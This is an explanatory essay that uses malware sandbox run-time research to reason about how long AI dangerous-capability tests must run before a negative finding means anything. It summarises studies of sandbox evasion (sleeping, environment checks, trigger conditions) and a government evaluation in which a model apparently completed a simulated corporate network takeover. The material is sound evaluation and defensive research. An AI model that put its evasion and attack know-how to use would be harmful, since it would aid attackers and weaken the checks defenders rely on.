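# Malware sandbox run times as a precedent for how long to test AI capabilities

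## What sandbox runs and capability tests try to establish

Malware is software written to do harm, and malware analysis is the work of finding out what a program does and whether it is malware. A standard method is to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated, monitored machine that records the program's behaviour. The run window is the length of time a sandbox lets a program run before stopping it. A person, or more often software, then reaches a verdict from the record.

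Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is newer than malware sandboxing but works in much the same way. An evaluator gives a model a task that would be worrying if the model could do it, such as breaking into a computer network, and sees how far it gets within a fixed allowance.

Malware sandbox runs and AI capability tests can both end with nothing found. People may then conclude that a behaviour or capability is absent because it did not appear in testing. This conclusion is called a negative finding. Based on it, a mail filter delivers the attachment, or a developer treats the model as safe to release in that respect. Malware analysts have worked this way since at least 2007, so their field has a longer record of how time limits affect verdicts.

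### One suspicious file

*A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways to learn what an unknown program does. Static analysis means inspecting the program without executing it, and dynamic analysis means watching it while it runs. Static analysis is limited because the analyst rarely has the source code, malware authors scramble the compiled program, and some behaviour depends on values, such as the current date, that are not in the file. *Malware Next-Generation Analysis*, a service that the US cybersecurity agency CISA runs for government bodies, combines the two methods automatically.

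Dynamic analysis is easiest to follow in CAPE, an open-source sandbox. The analyst starts by submitting a program. According to CAPE's *Submit an Analysis*, they can choose the virtual machine, set the date on its clock, pass command-line arguments to the program and set a timeout in seconds. Each choice limits what the program will have a chance to do.

CAPE then executes the sample, splitting the work between a host, which manages the analysis, and guests, the isolated virtual machines in which the sample runs. The developers suggest making the guest look like a computer in daily use, with browsing history, cookies and documents. A program built to steal documents can only reveal this behavior if the guest contains some.

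The monitoring works because an ordinary program can do little on its own. Egele and colleagues explain that it cannot open or create a file directly and must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. A sandbox that intercepts these calls gets a detailed log of what the program does to its surroundings, although malware that gains the operating system's own privileges can bypass the log. CAPE also keeps the files that the sample created, changed or deleted, its network traffic, screenshots of the desktop and a copy of the machine's memory.

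A run ends when the program exits or, if it would otherwise continue indefinitely, when the host stops it. Cuckoo, the older sandbox from which CAPE descends, had a default limit of 120 seconds, and two minutes is a common choice in the field. Trellix's *fmps file config analysis_tmo*, a manual page for a commercial file scanner, gives a default of 240 seconds. The scanner labels a file still under analysis at that point "unknown", which is more cautious than "clean".

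Finally, software turns the record into a verdict by comparing it with a set of rules, each describing a pattern of interest, and adding up points. In the scheme described in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assemblyline Verdicts*, the person who writes a rule sets its score. By default, a file that totals 1,000 or more is "malicious", and one that totals 0 to 299 is "informative". On the scale in Recorded Future's *Score meaning*, the attachment would score 8 or 9 out of 10, "likely malicious", if it had deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps. It would score 1 if it had done nothing of note before the cut-off. The definition of that score refers only to detection: "No (potentially) malicious behavior was detected."

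### One model

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a series of hacking tests on the model, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Capability tests require elicitation, which has only a faint parallel in sandbox runs. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A malware analyst starts the program and lets it act, but a tester has to give a model something to do, and its performance depends on the prompts and resources it gets. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of it criticise one another's work.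 A tester who skips elicitation risks underestimating the model because the test was poorly set up.

Much of the work in a capability test goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to work. A language model by itself only reads and writes text. The scaffold runs each command the model writes on an actual machine, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. In a related set of experiments, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold that also replaced the older part of a long session with a summary, so the model could keep working after the full history had outgrown what it could read at once.

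AISI used hacking puzzles, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called the "flag", and larger simulations called cyber ranges. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI limited the number of tokens a model could use in each attempt. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one, and token counts are the usual measure of how much computation a test run used. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes towards the limit, including its reasoning. Since a model normally rereads its history at every step, a long session uses up tokens quickly. AISI allowed up to 50 million per attempt on the harder puzzles and 100 million on the ranges.

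Scoring these tests takes little judgement, because testers check whether the model has the flag or, on a range, count the steps it completed. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts, and AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it has access to the network. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, but AISI did not conclude that it was incapable of such attacks. It had got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

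### Why finding something and finding nothing differ in weight

AISI was right to treat those two results differently, for reasons of logic more than caution. A positive result is a claim that something exists, and one example proves it. If the attachment encrypted the documents on the guest machine, it is a program that encrypts documents, even if every later run is quiet. Likewise, the three successful attempts on The Last Ones prove the capability despite the seven that failed.

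A sandbox run or capability test can establish that a behaviour is present by producing it once. A finding that the behaviour is absent covers all the conditions under which the program might run or the model might work: every machine, date, prompt, set of tools and length of run. Testers try only a small part of these conditions, so any justification for extending their result to the rest has to come from how they chose which ones to try.

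A positive result establishes that an event happened, but its meaning can still be in doubt. Legitimate programs also contact servers and inject code into other processes, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns users that Assemblyline sometimes raises false alarms. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the institute declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

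A negative result raises doubt about whether the test gave the event a fair chance to happen. CAPE's documentation cautions that automated analysis "is not deterministic" and that efforts to make malware behave in a virtual machine as it would on a real one may not always succeed. For AI tests, McFadyen and colleagues point out that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tasks that models solved only after tens of millions of tokens. A tester with a lower cap would have accurately recorded that the models failed those tasks within that cap.

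### Three things a negative can mean

"We found nothing" can mean at least three claims of very different strength, and much confusion comes from collecting evidence for one and reporting another.

The weakest claim is *not seen in this run*. It reports an observation, implies nothing about other runs, and is rarely wrong. Sandbox vendors mostly limit themselves to it. OPSWAT's *Report Verdict*, the scale for another commercial sandbox, uses "No Threat Detected" for a supported file that shows no capability typical of malware and "Undetermined" for an inconclusive analysis. The strongest reassurance on the scale, "Trusted", depends on where the file came from. A file gets that label only if it matches a list of known-good software or has a valid certificate from a reputable vendor, so a quiet run is not enough.

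*Not reachable with this effort* means that a person who spent a stated amount, using stated methods, would still fail to bring the behaviour out. Because this claim covers runs that nobody performed, one failed attempt is not enough to support it. The testers need repeated attempts and some reason to think that they elicited the behaviour competently. For AI, the claim can be useful even though it is conditional, because attackers have budgets too. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets bear on misuse by people with few resources, and results at high budgets on what well-resourced actors could achieve. The claim is less useful in malware analysis, because the sandbox gives the program only a few minutes, while on a victim's computer it may have weeks and the attacker loses nothing by waiting.

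The strongest claim is that the behaviour is *absent*, meaning that no machine, date, prompt, tool or budget would bring it out. A complete reading of a program's code could in principle establish that the harmful code is not there. Evaluators have no established equivalent for checking that a model lacks a skill however anyone asks for it. Failed attempts can support a claim of absence to varying degrees, but they cannot prove it.

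Cooling Tower shows how the three claims differ. AISI observed that Mythos Preview did not complete the range within 100 million tokens per attempt. It did not claim that nobody could get the model through with that many tokens, still less that the model lacked the ability. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the model) went on to complete both ranges. This doesn't establish what the earlier version could have done with more effort, but it shows that the first result did not hold for every version of Mythos Preview.

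### Why there is a limit at all

Longer and more varied testing makes a negative finding stronger, but sandbox operators have too many files to keep testing each one. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the security company detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day. Running each file for two minutes would keep about 700 virtual machines busy around the clock, not counting the time to reset them. Running each for an hour would take about 21,000. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues described choosing a run time as a search for a "sweet spot", because too long a run reduces the number of files an operator can handle and too short a run may end before the malware has shown anything. They also found no clear guidelines for locating it.

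AI evaluators test far fewer subjects than malware analysts do, but each test costs much more. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid around $10 for an average run and under $60 for the most expensive. The institute's suite of hacking puzzles has 71 tasks. At the average price, five attempts at each would cost roughly $3,500 per model, excluding pay for the staff who build the scaffold and read the transcripts. Long runs also take time, which is scarce if a release date is near.

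Another reason to cap a test is to compare models. In one series of measurements, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. It accepts that this understates what the models can do, because without the cap the newest ones succeed too often for the measure to work. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a failure under the cap is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

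Queues, budgets and the need for comparable scores determine when testing stops, and none of these pressures is related to how long a hidden behaviour takes to appear. A negative finding then has to rest on whatever testing took place. This raises two questions for AI. The first is whether an elicitation time fixed in advance can support a negative finding and, if so, which of the three statements it supports. The second is what a principled stopping rule would require. Such a rule is set before testing starts and specifies when testing may end and what the testers may then conclude.

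## How long sandboxes run a sample and what appears over time

Security companies and researchers settled on running samples for a few minutes before anyone had measured on a large scale what a longer run would add. Later measurements broadly support short runs for sorting large numbers of files into malicious and harmless, but give much less support for concluding that a file is harmless because it did nothing in that time.

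### Where the two-minute window came from

The figure of two minutes goes back to CWSandbox, an early automated sandbox that Willems, Holz and Freiling (2007) described in *Toward Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Using CWSandbox*. They wrote that running malware for two minutes "yielded the most accurate results" and left it enough time to copy itself, start other processes or connect to a server. Küchler and colleagues, who quote the passage, note that the claim is purely qualitative. Willems and colleagues did not say what experiments it was based on.

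Küchler and colleagues looked up the run window in 54 research papers and found values from 30 seconds to one hour. The most common were two minutes (14 papers) and five minutes (13 papers). Only a handful of papers gave a reason for their choice, and none had tested it. Fredrikson and colleagues (2010) chose two minutes because they had found that most malware with an immediate payload delivers it within that time. Burnap and colleagues (2018) described their five-minute window as arbitrary.

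The survey found no clear relationship between how many samples researchers had and how long they ran each one, though one might expect more samples to mean shorter runs. Researchers seem to have chosen run times by personal judgement. The differing run times make results hard to compare. If one team records malware for two minutes and another for ten, a difference in the accuracy of their detectors may come from the method or from the longer recordings.

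Security companies don't publish their settings, so Küchler and colleagues wrote a harmless Windows program that contacted their own server every ten seconds. The contacts showed how long each sandbox had let it run. They submitted the program to several online sandboxes and to VirusTotal, a service that passes uploaded files on to many antivirus companies. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it:

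- 23 ran it once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes.
- 4 shortened the program's pauses, so that all its contacts arrived in a burst, and ran it for at most two to three minutes.
- 5 ran it several times over the month, for two to three minutes each time.

A test with a harmless program can't show whether any of these companies run more suspicious files for longer, but the result still looks current for the default run time. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) reports a median analysis time of 157 seconds for 35 recent malware samples run through CAPE, with 95% taking no more than 194 seconds.

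Running the sample takes up most of a sandbox's time, which is why operators shorten the run. *Insights gained from constructing a large scale dynamic analysis platform* (2019) cites a comparison by Kirat and colleagues in which three environments each ran 100 samples for 15 seconds per sample. The environments processed 2.57 to 3.74 samples a minute, or one every 16 to 23 seconds, so restoring a clean machine took at most about 8 seconds. Faster restoring would save very little time if each sample ran for two minutes.

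Küchler and colleagues could find only one attempt before 2021 to measure how long a sample needs to run. Kilgallon, De La Rosa and Cavazos (2017) wanted to predict how long it takes a sample to reach a malicious score of five in Cuckoo. In a small experiment with 3,320 samples, 82% reached that score in less than a minute and 53% in no more than 20 seconds. These figures only cover how quickly a positive result arrives if there is one, so an operator can't tell from them when to give up on a file that has scored nothing.

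### Running 100,000 samples for 15 minutes

Küchler and colleagues then measured what longer runs reveal. Between November 2019 and May 2020, they collected about 86,000 malicious and 14,000 benign Windows programs from VirusTotal. They counted a program as malicious if at least five antivirus engines had flagged it, and as benign if none had flagged it after at least six months on VirusTotal. They ran each malicious program on the day it first appeared, because malware often depends on servers that soon go offline.

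Each sample ran for up to 15 minutes on a Windows 7 machine with an internet connection and simulated user activity. If a sample wrote a new program to disk and launched it, the clock restarted, since some malware does little except install other malware. The machine was an emulator, software that imitates a computer down to its processor. It recorded each execution so the researchers could replay it later and extract every system call and all the code that had run. Fully analyzing one sample took about an hour, even with 80 virtual machines processing the collection in parallel.

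The emulator also slowed the samples down. Programs took 1.4 to 3.7 times as long to reach the same point as they did in an ordinary Cuckoo sandbox. Küchler and colleagues report run times in emulator time, so fifteen minutes in their experiment correspond to roughly 4 to 11 minutes in an ordinary sandbox, and two minutes to about 30 to 90 seconds.

Measuring when new behaviour appears requires a definition of "new". System calls are easy to count, but a program that encrypts ten thousand documents makes the same few calls for each, and an analyst learns nothing from the last thousand. The researchers therefore also tracked the program's code, divided into basic blocks. A basic block is a short sequence of instructions that the processor executes without branching. When a block runs for the first time, the program is doing something new, at least at the level of its instructions.

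Code coverage is the share of a program's code that has run, and the experiment measured it against two different totals:

*relative coverage at time t = distinct blocks executed by time t ÷ distinct blocks executed in the whole run*

*absolute coverage = distinct blocks executed ÷ all blocks in the program*

Relative coverage is easy to calculate from the recording alone. Absolute coverage requires an estimate of how much code did not run, which is difficult when the malware is compressed or scrambled. Küchler and colleagues copied the program's memory just before the program ended, when most of its code should have been unpacked, and reconstructed the blocks from that copy.

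As a third measure, the researchers trained a machine-learning classifier on the system calls from different parts of the run and checked how well it told malware from harmless software. This tested whether the code that ran early is useful for detecting malware, which neither kind of coverage measures.

### What the later minutes added

Most programs exited before 15 minutes were up, so a longer window would have added nothing for them. Of the malicious samples that ran properly, more than half ended within the first minute and 81% ended before the tenth. Some may have quit because they had detected the sandbox, but this can't explain all the early exits, since 51% of the malicious samples that ended in the first minute had shown network activity.

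New code also appeared early. Taking all samples together, 97% of the code that ran during the 15 minutes had run by the end of the first minute, and 99% by the end of the third. The last five minutes added 0.2%. Because the many samples that ended quickly could have been driving the result, Küchler and colleagues repeated the calculation for only the samples still running at the end. Over 90% of the code in those samples had also run within a minute.

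The plateau is slightly less sharp when coverage includes code outside the sample, such as the Windows libraries it uses. At two minutes, relative coverage was 98.7% for the samples' own code and 91% for all code. By the tenth minute, the difference was less than half a percentage point.

The number of system calls, by contrast, kept rising almost linearly for as long as samples ran. In one randomly chosen sample, the first three minutes contained more than 90% of the code but only 16% of the system calls. The researchers concluded that later calls mostly repeat what the same code has already done.

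Their examination of the samples that lasted the full 15 minutes partly supports this. About 40% were repeating file operations, at least 10,000 per sample, and appeared to be infecting one file after another. Another 22% contacted remote servers throughout. At least 20% could receive user input through a graphical interface, and 11% kept waiting for some event inside the computer. Repetition explains the file infectors well, but a program waiting for a click or a command may do more once the input comes, so running it longer helps only if the input arrives in that time.

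The table below gives classifier results for 6,000 malicious and 1,500 benign samples that ran for at least five minutes. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| Minute of the run | Score using everything up to this minute | Score using this minute alone |
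|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| 5 | 0.965 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.966 | not reported |

Küchler and colleagues take this as evidence that longer recordings slightly harm classification, because repeated calls dilute the useful ones. The scores for the cumulative recordings differ by at most 0.003, so I read them as showing no real difference between one minute and ten. The scores for single minutes are more informative. A classifier that sees only the fourth minute still does well, so the later behaviour is useful, but it adds little for a classifier that has seen the first minute.

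This test provides limited evidence about undetected malware because at least five antivirus engines had already caught every malicious sample in it. Malware that most engines miss, perhaps because it does nothing suspicious for a long time, could not be included as malicious, so the classifier was not trained to recognise it.

### What the plateau leaves out

Relative coverage reaches 100% by the end of every run, whether the run lasts 15 minutes or 15 days, because its denominator is the code that ran during that run. It excludes code that would have run only after the run ended or on a particular date. The plateau therefore shows that little new code ran after the first minute or two of a 15-minute run, but not that the program had little left to do.

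A single run typically exposed between 10% and 40% of a sample's code, and the overall figure was 21.6%. If 97% of that ran within the first minute, the remaining 14 minutes added less than one percentage point of the programs' total code, while nearly four-fifths of the total never ran. Longer runs would evidently not have reached most of this code.

Unexecuted code is not necessarily suspicious, since any program contains functions that a given session doesn't use. The benign programs executed an average of 24% of their code, about the same as the malicious ones. But a sandbox run, even one well past the plateau, executes only a minority of the program.

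The collection's 3,911 samples of Blackmoon, a family of banking malware, look for particular programs on the victim's computer and try to inject code into them. None of those programs was running in the sandbox, so the samples exited almost at once, and a two-hour run would have recorded the same behavior as a two-minute one.

An even larger qualification is that, before calculating their results, Küchler and colleagues removed samples that had shown too little activity. To be included, a sample had to execute at least 4,000 basic blocks and make at least 50 meaningful system calls, such as disk or network operations. This removed 8,402 malicious and 1,456 benign samples, about a tenth of each group. The paper gives the shares as 10.5% and 10.9%, but the totals in its table give 9.8% and 10.4%.

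The researchers did this because they wanted to describe how malware behaves when it runs, and how many samples fail to run depends heavily on the sandbox. Some files were broken or lacked components they needed, and others had probably detected the emulator. The researchers warn that all their percentages refer to malware "that successfully executes".

The removed samples are the relevant ones for interpreting a quiet run. The 97% figure covers only samples that passed the activity threshold, so it doesn't show how long to wait for a file that has done almost nothing. Around one in ten malicious samples stayed below the threshold even with up to 15 minutes to run.

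The filter may also have let through some malware that it should have caught. A sample that detects the emulator and carries on with harmless activity would pass the threshold, and running that code early would strengthen the apparent plateau. Küchler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

They measured how often malware tries to outlast a sandbox by pausing before it acts. Their system skipped requests to sleep but recorded how long each pause would have been. About 14% of the malicious samples asked for at least one pause, usually a short one. Only 3.1% asked to sleep for more than three minutes, and 2.3% for more than ten. Extending a run from three minutes to ten would therefore outlast the pauses of only another 0.8% of samples, while skipping the pauses gets past nearly all of them.

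Of the 32 sandboxes that ran the test program, 28 did not skip pauses. Küchler and colleagues estimate that 2% to 3% of malware would escape such a sandbox completely. At the rate of 500,000 malicious files a day that Kaspersky reported, that would be 10,000 to 15,000 files a day. The estimate covers only the most common method of pausing.

### Network contacts keep appearing

Code coverage is a poor guide for an analyst who wants to know which servers a program contacts. One group of long-running samples in the 15-minute experiment contacted between 10 and 820 different internet addresses each. A program can use the same few blocks of code to contact all 820, so relative coverage would not increase after the first address, even though an analyst compiling a list of addresses to block would want all of them.

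Ten years earlier, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2011) studied this kind of behaviour in *Sandnet* by running 104,345 samples, typically for an hour each. The first five minutes contained only 23.6% of the endpoints (the addresses the samples connected to) and 6.1% of the flows (individual connections) seen over the full runs. After the first five minutes, 4.8% of the samples began using a network protocol they had not used before.

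If samples had opened connections at a constant rate over the hour, 8.3% of the flows would have started in the first five minutes. The actual share was lower, so traffic picked up after the start. A disproportionate share of new endpoints did appear in those five minutes, but three-quarters appeared later. Rossow and colleagues explain that the first few minutes mostly show malware setting itself up. They are often more interested in what it does afterwards, partly because many malicious programs are modular and receive updates from their operators.

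This result does not conflict with the plateau in code coverage, because the two studies used malware from different periods and counted different things. Code that is already running can keep contacting new addresses for as long as its operators supply them. Rossow and colleagues reported only two points in time, which can't show whether the number of endpoints was levelling off, so there is no sign that an hour was enough.

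In the hour-long runs, only 43.8% of samples showed any network activity. Rossow and colleagues suspected that the others were invalid files, worked only on the local computer, needed a user to do something, or had detected the analysis. Each explanation would call for a different response, and for most of them a longer run would make no difference.

The right run time therefore depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Küchler and colleagues recommend two minutes, adjusted for the sandbox's slowdown, for classifying samples or reporting generally on their behaviour. They accept that longer runs can be useful for collecting network contacts, but consider an hour impractical in most settings. They also ask researchers to justify their choice of run time by the purpose of the study.

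### The chance of seeing more after three minutes

In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how likely a longer run is to reveal anything more, such as a fourth or fifth minute after the first three. They looked for threat intelligence, meaning information about an attack that helps defenders recognise or stop it. They decided what counted by matching the recorded behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The study covered 111,747 malware samples, according to the publisher's summary, *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* (HEP Journals, 2026).

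The estimate uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare events at the far end of a distribution, such as the highest flood in a century. In a sandbox run, the rare event is a late discovery. Such a model generally works in three steps:

1. The analyst records when new pieces of information appear during the runs. Most appear early, and a few appear much later.
2. The analyst fits a curve to the late arrivals in particular. A curve fitted to all the data would mostly describe the first seconds, where there is the most data, and might be badly wrong about the end.
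3. From the fitted curve, the analyst reads off the probability that something new will still appear after a given time.

Wang and colleagues put the probability of obtaining further intelligence at 9.2% after three minutes and 7.4% after five. They give both figures at a 95% confidence level, which describes the statistical uncertainty of the estimates, not the chance that a file is harmless. HEP Journals add a figure of 5.6% after ten minutes and recommend a window of three to five minutes.

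Doubling the run from five minutes to ten reduced the chance of missing something by only about a quarter. If each further doubling had the same effect, it would take about six more doublings, or a run of over ten hours, to bring the chance down to 1%. Three data points are too few to show that this trend continues, but they give no reason to think that a slightly longer run would make the remaining risk negligible.

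For bulk collection, stopping at three minutes can still make sense. Not counting the time to reset machines, 1,000 minutes of sandbox time is enough to run 333 files for three minutes each or 100 files for ten. If the probability applies to each file separately, about 31 of the 333 would have shown more behavior in a longer run. But the operator can examine 233 additional files, most of which will show within three minutes whatever they would show in a longer run. An operator who wants as much intelligence as possible from a limited number of machines should therefore choose the shorter runs.

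For someone who has to vouch for one particular file, a chance of about one in eleven that there is more to see is high if the file is going onto a hospital's network, and the 233 other files don't make up for it. That chance is also an average over a large collection of malware, much of which had presumably shown plenty by the third minute. A file that has shown nothing by then could be more or less likely than average to do something later.

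The probability also applies only to continuing the same run on the same machine. A model fitted to late arrivals can describe slow malware, but its data can't include behaviour that never appeared because the condition that triggers it was missing. So even a probability close to zero would support only the conclusion that more time in this sandbox would be unlikely to add anything.

### How later studies used the two-minute result

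After Küchler and colleagues published their measurements, other researchers could cite evidence for a short run time, whereas earlier researchers had relied on habit. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) did so in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, which measured how often malware uses known methods of resisting analysis. They ran 183,340 malicious and benign programs and cited the plateau at two minutes as the reason for a five-minute limit. Their monitoring software more than doubled the time programs took, so five minutes in their sandbox was equivalent to about two minutes and twenty seconds without it.

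They said they were not trying to observe each sample's complete behaviour. They expected malware to check for analysis tools within the first few seconds, in which case a short run would be enough. Their results only partly support this. Ordinary malware had a 47% probability of making its first check in the first tenth of the run, and 11% of samples were still making checks in the last tenth. More checks could have followed in runs that the sandbox cut short.

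Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) relied on the same result in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, which compared classifiers using features from a program's file with classifiers using features from its behaviour in a sandbox. They ran each sample for up to five minutes, citing the two-minute plateau and the slowdown from their own monitoring, which made five minutes equivalent to a little over two minutes at normal speed. Averaged over the classes of malware, the classifier that used behaviour recognised 92.0% of malicious samples, compared with 96.7% for the one that used files.

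Dambra and colleagues suggest that some samples may have shown too little behavior in the sandbox, for example because they evaded it or because their control server was offline. The researchers used the same time limit throughout, so we can't tell from their experiment whether longer runs would have narrowed the gap.

Both teams were more cautious than necessary in one respect. They converted their own run times to normal speed and compared them with the two minutes that Küchler and colleagues had reported. But Küchler and colleagues measured those two minutes in a slow emulator, where two minutes corresponds to about 30 to 90 seconds in an ordinary sandbox. A little over two minutes at normal speed therefore left some margin.

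Both papers restate the original result as a finding about the code that malware executes, without mentioning that it excludes inactive samples or that most of the code never ran. The original malware was also fresh, whereas 37.8% of the samples in the main collection of Dambra and colleagues had first appeared more than a year before. Older samples probably stop sooner, as Küchler and colleagues point out, because the servers they need may no longer exist. A short run would then capture most of what an old sample does in the sandbox, but it could miss much of what the same program did when it was new.

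Küchler and colleagues based the two-minute figure on six months of malware, and they advised operators to repeat the measurement regularly on recent samples and adjust their sandboxes to match. Dambra and colleagues adopted the figure unchanged, although they collected their main set of malware between August 2021 and March 2022, more than a year after the original measurements ended.

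## Malware behaviour that a longer run does not reveal

Conditional behaviour appears only when a trigger condition holds, such as a date, a command or a particular kind of machine. In a sandbox that doesn't meet the condition, a sample could run for a month without showing the behaviour. Repeating the run-time measurements on newer malware would therefore show how long to wait for late behaviour, which appears in the sandbox given enough time, but it would not help analysts find conditional behaviour.

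As long as conditions in the sandbox stay the same, the chance of seeing a given behaviour has two parts:

*chance of seeing it within time t = chance that the sandbox meets the trigger × chance that it appears within t once the trigger is met*

When malware waits for a trigger, a longer run makes its behaviour more likely to appear only if the sandbox would meet that trigger. If one sandbox in five would meet the trigger, an analyst who picks one at random has at most a 20% chance of seeing the behaviour, however long the run.

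### Four reasons for a quiet run

Some malware acts only on a certain date or after a delay. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) gives the example of Michelangelo, a virus that delivered its payload only on 6 March. An analyst who started it on 7 March would have had to wait almost a year. This is the only cause of missed behaviour that waiting can in principle overcome, and waiting does not always work. Some variants of the Bagle worm switched themselves off after a certain date, so an analyst who started after that date would have seen nothing, however long the run.

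Other malware waits for a command or needs a server. A bot is a malicious program that takes commands from a remote operator, and Moser and colleagues note that bots of the time could typically understand more than 100 of them. A sandbox run is likely to show none of the actions these commands trigger, because nobody sends the bot a command. Waiting may even reduce the chance of receiving one, since operators abandon their servers and defenders shut them down.

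A program may also be on the wrong kind of machine, like the Blackmoon samples that found no banking software to attack. The Kriz virus copied itself onto the computer the first time it ran and then quit. It did harm only on a later run, when the copy was already there. A sandbox that restores a clean machine before each run would record only the harmless first run.

Finally, the program may recognise the analysis environment and then quit or do something innocuous. A longer run doesn't help because the signs of analysis remain throughout. This problem is also harder to fix than a missing file or command, because an analyst can't do without monitoring altogether.

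### Making a program take the other branch

Moser and colleagues wanted to find out what malware would do under different conditions without having to create those conditions. Their system worked as follows:

1. It ran the program in an emulator and labelled data that came from outside the program, such as the current time, the contents of a file or a message from the network.
2. When the program made a decision based on labelled data, the system saved a snapshot of the program's memory and let it continue.
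3. When the program tried to exit, or after 20 seconds, the system restored the snapshot, changed the data so that the decision went the other way, and let the program continue from there.

The program may have copied the data or used it in a calculation, so the system tracked these connections and updated all the related values together. Changing the data in only one place might have put the program in a state that could never occur on a real computer.

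The researchers tested 308 malicious programs from 92 families, which they received from an antivirus company and used without selection. Of these, 229 read at least one of the kinds of data that the system tracked, and 172 based a decision on that data. Exploring the other branches increased the amount of code executed by less than 10% in 21 of the 172, by 10% to 50% in 71, by 50% to 200% in 37, and by more than 200% in 43. The largest increase, over 3,400%, was in a worm that delivered its payload only if its own file had a certain name.

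Moser and colleagues conclude that almost half of the samples contained significant hidden functionality, counting the 151 of 308 programs (49%) whose coverage rose by more than 10%. This is a generous reading, since additional code isn't necessarily harmful. For example, many programs check whether another copy of themselves is already running, and the alternative branch just exits. But the system also found the attack that the Blaster worm was to launch after 15 August and the dates that would trigger it. It also matched a bot's commands to the resulting actions.

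The researchers allowed at most 100 seconds per sample, less than the usual two-minute run. They got more out of that time by exploring different conditions. In 42% of the samples, some branches were still unexplored when the time ran out, so a longer analysis would have helped by covering more conditions.

### Finding code that did not run

*Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* (Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to find hidden behaviour without trying to trigger it. Malware authors often reuse code, so a function that stays inactive in one program may already have run in another. The researchers' system, Reanimator, ran a sample in a sandbox called Anubis and monitored it for any of nine behaviours, such as sending spam or recording keystrokes. When it detected one, it identified the code responsible and built a model of that code's structure.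 It could then search other programs for similar code, including code that had not run.

The researchers obtained the first models from a bot whose source code they had. They connected it to their own server and ordered it to perform various actions. They then searched 14,761 other samples, most of them probably bots, for matches and compared these with what each sample had done in a single Anubis run.

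| Behaviour | Samples that showed it in the sandbox | Samples with matching code | Samples in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a back door | 2,854 | 1,061 | 543 |
| Sending spam | 207 | 613 | 0 |
| Intercepting network traffic | 163 | 474 | 0 |
| Stopping other programs, such as antivirus software | 4 | 462 | 0 |
| Flooding a target with traffic | 0 | 513 | 0 |
| Recording keystrokes | 0 | 413 | 0 |

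The sandbox runs gave no sign that any of the 14,761 samples could record keystrokes, but at least 413 apparently contained code for it. The true number is probably higher, because each model describes only one way of programming a behaviour. The back-door model missed most of the samples that had opened a back door in the sandbox, and the spam model matched none of the samples that had sent spam.

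A code match shows that a program has a function, but not that anyone uses it. Milani Comparetti and colleagues suspect that bot operators rarely or never used the simple spam function they had modelled, because better ones existed. False matches seem to be a smaller problem, since the researchers found no matches in 1,949 files from a Windows installation.

Reanimator produced a similar result with 77 samples of Pushdo, a program that installs other malware. Only one sent spam in the sandbox, while 43 contained the code for it. But Reanimator can only recognise a behaviour after some sample has performed it in the sandbox. If every sample that has a function is set to run it on the same future date, Reanimator won't find it before then.

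### The same malware on users' computers

Both experiments show what a sandbox can miss, but they did not measure how much malware varies on the computers it infects. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) did, using records from an antivirus company. During 2018, the company's software recorded 7.6 million program executions on 5.4 million Windows computers, before it could tell whether the programs were harmful. The researchers later identified 2,424 of the programs as malware and 22,443 as benign. Each had run on at least ten machines.

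Researchers counted actions, such as creating a file or changing a Windows setting, and compared executions of the same program on different machines within a week. They ranked each program's executions by number of actions and calculated the interquartile range, which is the difference between the counts a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking. The median range was 59 actions for malware and 8 for benign programs. The average execution in the whole collection had 150 actions, so a difference of 59 is large.

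These recordings were not limited to a few minutes, and the researchers kept only programs that had ended normally, so short runs can't explain the differences. They identified the version of Windows as one cause. On vulnerable Windows 7 machines, the Ramnit worm tried to gain additional privileges if it didn't already have them, which produced a burst of activity. It skipped that step on other machines. An analyst who saw the burst in a Windows 7 sandbox might write a detection rule that fails on many infected computers.

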